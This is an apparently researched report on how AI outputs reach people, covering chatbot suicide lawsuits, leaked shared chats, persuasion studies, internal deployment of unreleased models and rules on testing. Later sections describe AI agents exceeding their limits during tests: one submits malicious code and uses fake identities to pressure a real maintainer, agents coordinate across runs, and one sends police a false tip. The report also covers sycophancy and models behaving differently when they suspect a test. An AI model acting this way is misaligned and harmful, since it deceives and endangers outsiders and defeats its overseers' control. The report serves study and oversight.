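OpenAI denies responsibility. According to PolitiFact, it answered that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms, which forbid using the chatbot for self-harm. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* quotes the court filing, in which OpenAI blames any harm at least partly on his "misuse" of the product, including "unforeseeable use". Defence lawyers often list every argument available, and the claim of unforeseeable use looks weak because OpenAI had estimated a month earlier how many users show signs of suicidal planning every week.

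The argument about risk factors is more serious, because if Adam was already in danger, he might have died without ChatGPT. But a bad answer is also most likely to affect someone who is already in danger, so his vulnerability doesn't make the product safe. The transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote to him, but not what he would have done if it had answered differently or not at all.

The court has not decided any of this. California has coordinated Raine with other lawsuits over GPT-4o, which the plaintiffs call a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among the cases. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

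Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco in October. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect these to join the coordinated cases. On the same day, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits, following Florida's in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds.

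### Why privacy can raise the risk

When Grok posted altered photographs on X, the victims' friends could see and report them, and researchers could count them within days. A private conversation has no bystanders who can do this. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but thought her job search was the cause. Anyone close to her who had read the messages would have known that she was suicidal.

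The company could act as the bystander, because it has the conversations. But the small OpenAI team that reads disturbing chats cannot keep up with them, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Spending five minutes on each of 1.2 million people a week would take 100,000 hours, the full working time of 2,500 employees, and they would probably often be too late to help.

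Automatic alerts need fewer staff. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that include safety notifications about a teenager's use. In February 2026, it announced a similar feature for adults, who would choose a trusted contact in advance. These alerts don't always work. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report of such failures. Making the system more sensitive would catch more real emergencies, but it would also reveal more harmless conversations to parents, which could itself endanger a teenager who is afraid of a parent.

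A chatbot also adapts to the person it is talking to. A magazine article is the same for everyone who reads it, whereas a chatbot can take up one person's fears or false beliefs and build on them for weeks. The attorneys general object to what they call sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, and to its imitation of human emotion. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. (This is the same share as for suicidal planning, and the two groups overlap.)

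Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI called this "exactly the kind of breakdown we are working to prevent" in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post published on the day the Raines sued. Two months later, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of especially difficult long conversations. Somebody who confides in a chatbot every night might have ten such conversations in two weeks. If each had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40%.

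Outside researchers can see almost none of these conversations. If a model gave the same bad answer in 10,000 of them, each user would see it once and might take it for a one-off. Only the company could notice the pattern. OpenAI's percentages are useful, but OpenAI defined the categories, built the detector and decided what to publish. Lawsuits reveal individual conversations in detail, but those are the ones that ended worst, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are.

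People still have good reasons to want this privacy. They ask chatbots about symptoms they are ashamed to show a doctor, or how to leave a violent partner who reads their mail. Someone with suicidal thoughts may feel able to write about them only because no one will tell an employer or call the police. If users expected dark remarks to set off an alert, some would stop making them, and ChatGPT couldn't direct those users to a crisis line. Without a chatbot, Rottenberg might have told her best friend or no one at all.

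A company could keep conversations from the public and still give vetted researchers samples with identifying details removed. This would help researchers find patterns without letting an outsider follow any particular person's conversation.

### Persuasion, one person at a time

More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and each answer normally has one reader. A chatbot's mistake often recurs in different words across many conversations, so the number of people who see any one message doesn't show how widespread the mistake is. A change to the model affects all these conversations at once, for better or worse. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update and other safeguards reduced the rate of replies that broke its self-harm guidelines by 65%.

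The same is true of influence on opinions. In the largest experiments on the subject, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which ran for two to ten rounds of messages and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

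To test whether conversation matters, the researchers gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message instead of a conversation. Such a message moved people by about seven points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about ten. The table compares this gain with the effects of other changes.

| Change | Extra persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
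| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

The last row is evidence against the common fear that a model becomes much more persuasive when it is given personal details about someone. Telling the model about a person's opinions, and in some versions also age, gender and party, never added more than one point. A model can still adapt during a conversation by answering the objections a person raises, which may be part of why conversations persuade more than fixed messages. The experiments were about political opinions, so they provide little evidence about how a chatbot affects a lonely person who has talked to it for months.

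The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims. Participants could not easily check these claims, and many were wrong. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

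In newer experiments, AI was also more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the fundraisers. Much of its advantage came from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

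These effects fade. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the immediate effect remained. In the newer experiments, talking to the AI initially moved participants' opinions by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points remained five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Talking to a chatbot every day could renew the effect before it wears off, though neither set of experiments tested this.

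A propagandist still gains more from reaching an audience than from holding a conversation. If talking to someone is one and a half times as effective as showing them a message, a message that reaches two people does more than a conversation with one. Audiences can differ in size by far more than twofold, as those of the "Fish Food" tweets did. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure varies far more across digital content than persuasiveness does. They add that conversations like those in their study, which had a median length of 14 minutes, are hard to bring about unless people are paid.

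A company with a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because people already come to talk to the chatbot. If its model leaned slightly toward one side of an issue, the lean could affect millions of conversations, with nobody there to argue the other side. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade, so its effect is probably smaller than in the experiments. But an outsider could only find the lean by testing the model, because counting readers wouldn't reveal it.

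### ChatGPT conversations in Google's results

A conversation that starts with one reader can gain others later. ChatGPT's share button turns a conversation into a web page with its own link, which the user can send to a friend. In 2025 the sharing window also had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", and smaller text below it explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. If the user left the box unchecked, anyone with the link could still open the page, but search engines were not supposed to list it.

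In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 of these conversations by searching Google for the part of the web address common to all shared chats. The pages didn't display the user's name, but some people had typed in names, places and other details that could identify them while discussing subjects such as their mental health.

Users had to press a button and tick a box before search engines could list their chats, so in a narrow sense they had agreed to it. Many probably thought they were only making the link work for the person they sent it to. On 31 July, OpenAI removed the checkbox. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called the feature a short-lived experiment that had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. He said OpenAI was working to get the pages removed from search engines.

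Removing a page from Google's search results doesn't remove copies saved elsewhere. Henk van Ess, a Dutch investigator, found more than 110,000 shared ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had separately collected nearly 100,000. These collections may overlap, and users may have posted some of the links openly. Even so, the archive held about 24 times as many conversations as Fast Company had found in Google, so the search results had understated how many were public.

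The leak also gave outsiders a rare look at what people say to ChatGPT. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 archived conversations and found that ChatGPT began its answers with words like "yes" or "correct" almost ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong", which fits the complaint about sycophancy. The sample isn't representative, because it includes only conversations that somebody wanted to share. The people in them also never agreed to take part in a study.

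### Grok's shared chats and Meta's public feed

Grok's share button didn't have a checkbox. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, and that users had received no warning that sharing a conversation would make it searchable. That is about 80 times the number Fast Company found for ChatGPT, although Grok had far fewer users. The counting methods differed, but the missing checkbox probably explains much of the gap.

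Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, had a more public design, with a feed called Discover where users could post their conversations for strangers to read. By June, journalists had found people there asking about medical conditions and legal troubles, apparently unaware that others could see their questions. Some were using accounts with their real names. Meta said that conversations stayed private unless the user chose to post them, and it later added a warning.

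A tester could have found the problem in these cases in a few minutes by pressing the share button and checking what happened to the page. Watching a few ordinary users do the same would have been better still, because the designers already knew what the button did. Testing the models' capabilities would not have revealed the problem, and none of these cases involved a hacker.

### Disclosure in lawsuits and under records laws

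Deleting a conversation doesn't always get rid of it. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep records of ChatGPT's output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new records ended that September. The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

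The new readers are the publishers' lawyers and experts, who have to keep the conversations confidential, so the chats are much less exposed than they would be in a public feed. But the users had nothing to do with the dispute and no say in who would read their conversations. Removing names also protects them less when they have described their job, town and illness in the same chat.

In Raine, the transcripts are evidence about the death. OpenAI complained that the parents had quoted selectively, and gave the court the full conversations under seal, so the public could not read them. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, and that the court would decide what becomes public (OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025)). The family's choice may let outsiders judge both sides' accounts, but it also means that a boy's private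 conversations may be published after his death, when he can no longer consent.

Public officials' chatbot conversations can be released under records laws. In March 2025, New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain some of then technology secretary Peter Kyle's exchanges with ChatGPT. Later that year, journalists in Washington state obtained thousands of pages of chat logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham, where staff had used ChatGPT to draft letters and policy documents. Such disclosure is mostly good, because residents have an interest in knowing how their city writes its policies, but an employee who had also asked about a health problem on the same account might object.

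### Exposure over the life of a conversation

A private output can become public after the model produces it. On the day ChatGPT answers a question, an assessor can correctly count one reader. A year later, the same answer may be in search results, an archive or a court file, though neither the text nor the model has changed. Other people could read the conversation as long as a copy exists.

The estimate should therefore include how long the company keeps the conversation. Suppose each stored conversation has a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of reaching people its author never intended. Over ten years the chance is nearly 10%. If the company deletes the conversation after 30 days and no copies remain, the chance is less than 0.1%. At any low yearly rate, keeping a conversation for ten years carries roughly 120 times the chance of exposure of keeping it for a month.

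This calculation is too reassuring in one respect, because conversations don't leak independently. A single careless change to a share button, or a single court order, can expose thousands or millions of them at once. A company might go years without an incident and then have a very large one, so a clean record is weak evidence that its storage is safe.

Making a conversation public is also much easier than making it private again. OpenAI could remove its checkbox in a day, but it couldn't take back the copies other people had already made. Before release, an assessor should find out what the share button does by default, whether search engines and archives can reach shared pages, how long the company keeps deleted conversations, and which employees or courts could read them. The assessor should check again whenever any of these changes, even if the model stays the same.

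## Unreleased models and agents that can publish by themselves

Developers use models inside their own organisations long before release, and sometimes without planning a release. This is called internal deployment. Outsiders cannot read or share such a model's answers, but it can still affect them through the products it helps to build and, increasingly, through tools that let it act on the internet.

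### What developers do with unreleased models

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used Model 2 and Mythos 5, another of its most capable models, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. In agentic work, a model carries out a long task by running programs and using other tools. Generated data can be used to train later models. Anthropic found Model 2 noticeably better at many internal tasks, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

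*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three ways internal use of a model differs from public use: the model's configuration, its privileged access, and the high stakes of the work. An employee's version may lack some of the misuse filters that a customer's version usually has. It may also be able to change the code that trains the next model, while a customer's version usually can't touch the developer's own systems.

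These systems have few users but can produce very many outputs, because agents run unattended. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of tests, training runs and other agent activity for incidents similar to four it had already found (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). If only one transcript in 10 million had recorded harm to an outsider, there would have been 48 cases.

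### How a model can do harm without a release

Someone could steal an unreleased model. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Withholding the model from customers does little to prevent theft, because customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, which stay on servers the developer controls. The risk of theft therefore depends mostly on the developer's security.

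An employee could misuse it. For harm through one recipient, a small group of users is a real advantage. At the one-in-a-million chance per person used earlier, the chance that at least one of 5,000 employees is able and willing to do the harm is about 0.5%, compared with near certainty for 100 million customers. But employees with fewer filters and more expertise may each be more dangerous. At one in 10,000 per person, the chance among the 5,000 rises to 39%. (All these numbers are invented.)

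*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, considers a larger form of misuse, in which a few people at one company could use models that nobody else has to gain economic or political power. Outsiders might not notice until it was too late to respond.

Faults can also pass into later models. The web text discussed earlier influences a new model only if it ends up in the training data, but a developer that uses a model to generate data may train on that model's output on purpose. If Model 2 had a subtle tendency to flatter users, and Anthropic trained a public model on its answers, millions of people could be flattered without ever using Model 2. Faults in code can spread in a similar way. Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find than an ordinary mistake. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models used inside a lab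 would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases, though this is only modest reassurance about the stronger models that followed.

Apollo's report also describes a developer that lets its models do more and more of the research on their successors. Progress speeds up, staff check a shrinking share of the work, and a model with the wrong goals could shape the next one. Outsiders would have little chance to object because they couldn't see it happening. Apollo acknowledges that its knowledge of internal deployment is limited for the same reason.

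Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that certain kinds of misalignment, meaning a model's failure to act as its developer intends, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through external use. The claim doesn't cover customers who misuse a model that works as intended.

### What SB 53 and the EU code require

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that most legal duties begin when a company releases a model, and that companies have to disclose very little about internal use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a partial exception. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use and from a model evading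 human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials can read them but the public can't. SB 53 also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the developer makes it available to others, so a model like Model 2 would never need one. "Catastrophic" is also a high bar, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

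The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to manage the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to protect its weights from thieves and insiders. They must also complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the EU market.

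The AI Act is less clear about models that never reach the market. Its introductory text says that a company's own model does not count as on the market if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises staff meetings would probably fit this description. A model that writes much of the code and training data for a public chatbot may not, but the Act doesn't say how essential its contribution has to be.

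### The debate in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The article relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, who said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all, though some thought the problem was fixable.

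The sources were anonymous and the test results are not public, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were. Outsiders mostly learn about unreleased models when a company chooses to show what they can do, as Anthropic did with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or when something goes wrong. Mills attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to unreleased models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents carried out the hack during testing.

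There is a good case for holding a dangerous model back. Criminals can't ask it for help, and people in distress can't come to depend on it. The developer gains time to find faults, and can change or delete the model without disrupting customers. If the developer planned to publish the weights, waiting also keeps that decision reversible, because nobody can recall copies once people have downloaded them.

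A company can also withhold only part of what a model can do. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By early September, it planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This keeps most of the benefit to customers and, if the limits work, removes some of the most dangerous uses.

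Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

Anthropic's statement is right about theft, inherited faults and automated research, since withholding a model leaves all three risks largely unchanged. The statement also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because the company earns money from releasing models. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because withholding a model reduces misuse by the public, while limits on internal use address the other risks. The worst combination would be to withhold a model from the public while staff used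 it as freely as before, because the developer might then assume it had dealt with the risk. Using the extra time for testing also carries some risk, since testers have to run the model and may give it access to the outside world.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered this risk on 28 July 2026. It was running Mythos 5 and six other models on a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent tries to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the team stopped the tests within about an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

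In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The model created fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer, who had no connection with the exercise, refused. A member of the public had also become suspicious and examined the code in an isolated environment.

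AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the website that hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found what it had left there and used it. The runs were meant to be independent, but the agents could reach one another through GitHub.

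AISI's August report says its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". Its October summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says more firmly that the incident caused no real-world harm. That seems right if harm means damaged systems or stolen data. But a stranger spent time dealing with invented people who were trying to deceive them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Mythos 5's actions "impacted real people and organizations" in nine of its 43 runs. AISI also admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

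The test was partly to blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it look as if the agent could not succeed within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay off public websites, because it hadn't thought it needed to. Neither problem fully explains what happened, since agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In an earlier case, the model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic judged the overreach somewhat less severe this time because the model first tried methods within the rules. But Anthropic considered the dishonesty worse, and had never before seen the model manipulate real people in this way.

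### What happened when researchers replayed it

During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether this belief explained the attack by replaying the run with simulated tools that could not affect anyone (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They started the replay just before the model submitted the malicious code, and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

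After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit instruction was far more effective than facts about who would be hurt, but still not reliable.

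In Anthropic's own replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, or 5% if the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum", which could explain why AISI's edits had so little effect, since AISI's replays began after the model had prepared the attack. The two teams also edited different material, so timing may not be the whole reason.

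Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises to see whether the problem was limited to Mythos 5.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason its reasoning gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
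| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 offers limited reassurance, because a more capable model might overcome the obstacles. The low rates for the newest Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. These models recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure could overstate how badly it would behave in a real situation, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the tool results were fabricated.

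### An agent's tools are its exposure pathways

A language model by itself produces only text. In an agent, some of that text is a request to use a tool, such as a command to run a program or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. If the tool sends email, the model's output can reach a stranger without anyone reading it first and deciding to publish it.

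The ways an agent's outputs can become public therefore depend on what its tools can do, regardless of why the developer provided them. AISI gave Mythos 5 an internet connection without intending to let it post on GitHub, but a connection that can download a program can usually also submit a form or send a message. If the same model had produced the same malicious code on a machine with no outside connection, the code would have stayed in a log until a researcher read it.

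When an agent can publish by itself, the size of an output's first audience is a poor guide to the danger. A single reviewer may decide whether to accept a proposed change to a software project, but if that person approves it, the code can reach everyone who installs the next version. If 50,000 people would install it and the chance of approval is 2%, the submission exposes 1,000 people on average, although most likely it exposes none.

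A fairly weak model can cause trouble if it has the wrong permission. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a site about unsolved murders, the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip, posing as someone who remembered seeing a person near the scene. Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

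A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also blocks harmful actions that the developer didn't think of. Software outside the model has to enforce the list, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in AISI's replays even after being told not to. Developers can also require a person to approve actions that reach outsiders, though people who have to approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

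Testers can also be wrong about which tools an agent has. In all four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the real internet, and the model gained unauthorised access to outside systems. One incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An assessor should therefore try to send something out of the test environment before putting a model in it.

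Both organisations have since closed some of these pathways. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by 1 October it had introduced tighter internet controls and monitoring during the tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These restrictions make the tests somewhat less realistic, since an agent cut off from the internet can't show everything it would do with a connection, and a simulated internet may not fool the strongest models. They are easier to impose on a test than on an agent doing a company's daily work, which may need to send messages and change code to be useful.

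## Should safety assessment start from exposure or from capability?

An assessor with limited time can start by testing what a model can do, or by tracing where its outputs will go and whom they will affect. The large AI companies mostly start with capability. Critics argue this is the wrong place to start. European law uses both approaches.

### The argument that safety depends on context

The best-known criticism of starting from capability is *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

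One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a document. The harm comes from the document, which the model has no access to. To make a model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any email, including ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences are outside the model, in software that scans incoming mail and blocks known malicious addresses.

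They apply the same reasoning to weapons and disinformation. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories, then add the misleading context separately.

Context here means much more than audience size. A phishing email needs only one reader, and its risk depends on whether a filter stops it and whether that reader opens the document. The essay therefore offers support for examining the whole exposure pathway, but little for counting readers.

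Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to deliberate misuse. They accept that models should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but corrected this after a reader objected. A model has no way to verify consent, so a developer can only block all nudes. They consider that worthwhile because refusing all nudes does society far less harm than refusing all emails would. X made a similar choice when it stopped Grok's account from putting any real person in revealing clothing.

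The phishing example is weaker for today's agents because it has the model write only the email while the criminal does the rest. If an agent writes the email, builds the fake page and sends the message, the evidence of fraud is in its record, where the agent or a monitor could recognise it. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several accounts.

The essay also cited an analysis which found that the openly released models of the time added little risk in cybersecurity. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended testing models for early warning of such abilities, so capability tests are important even in their approach.

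### Why developers start with capability

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* replied to the essay in May 2024. O'Keefe agrees that many safety measures belong in the surrounding system, but argues that others work best in the model and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and mainly about where an assessor should look by default.

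Developers usually check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, describes these thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. To set them, staff at Google DeepMind first identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimum abilities it would need to do so (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). These thresholds therefore already reflect some thinking about how harm could occur.

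Starting with capability is practical because a developer can test a model before anyone outside has used it. The developer can only guess then how many customers the model will have and what products they will build. Exposure can also change suddenly, as it did when Google began showing AI Overviews on most searches for brand names. Capability test results remain valid after such a change if the model and its tools stay the same.

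The case for starting from capability is strongest for help with a weapon, because one capable recipient is enough to cause the harm. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being able and willing to do the harm, as assumed earlier, a release to 100 trusted testers has only about a 0.01% chance of reaching such a person. Once many millions of people have access, the release will almost certainly reach at least one, so the exact number of users hardly matters. If tests show that the model can't provide useful help, the risk is low at every audience size.

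A safeguard in the model can also protect people across every channel. If Grok had refused to undress people in photos, it would have refused in public replies, through the edit button and in the app. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model often leave the burden to others. For example, when anyone can fake a realistic photograph, everyone has to be more careful about trusting photographs.

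Capability thresholds are designed to detect dangerous strengths, so they are much less useful for ordinary errors such as false labels, which usually come from weaknesses. A more capable system than TransUnion's, for example, would have confused fewer people who shared a name. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk". They want companies to also set limits for harms such as large-scale discrimination, which can build up without any single catastrophe.

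### How company frameworks combine the two

Current frameworks usually begin with capability and consider exposure later. Under version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first external release. If the model reaches none of the thresholds, the company considers its risk acceptable for the severe harms the framework covers. If the model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company decides whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In making that decision, it considers the "scope of the deployment", the history of similar incidents, and what other public models can already do.

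The framework makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For these, the company may skip the full capability assessment if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The company requires safeguards against customer misuse only for external releases. For models that could greatly speed up AI research or cause harm through misalignment, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use.

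OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly bases the timing of safeguards on a model's capability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, exposure affects which safeguards a model with High cyber capability needs. External release requires protection against misuse, while large-scale internal use probably requires protection against the model acting against the company's intentions.

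In August 2026, OpenAI acted on evidence of dangerous capabilities before release. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. These models had no customers yet, so an assessment that counted only customers would have found no exposure.

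OpenAI's response, however, relied heavily on limiting exposure. The company separated risky work from the internet and expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. It also plans to revise its framework to reflect the environments in which models operate.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat persuasion differently. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed it from its Preparedness Framework and would address it through terms of service and monitoring. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but finds OpenAI's reasons for dropping the category unconvincing.

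The "Fish Food" tweets support OpenAI's choice in the case of public propaganda, since the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the text. But they are weak evidence about private conversations. A model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests would be dangerous even with no followers, and only a capability test could give much warning of that danger.

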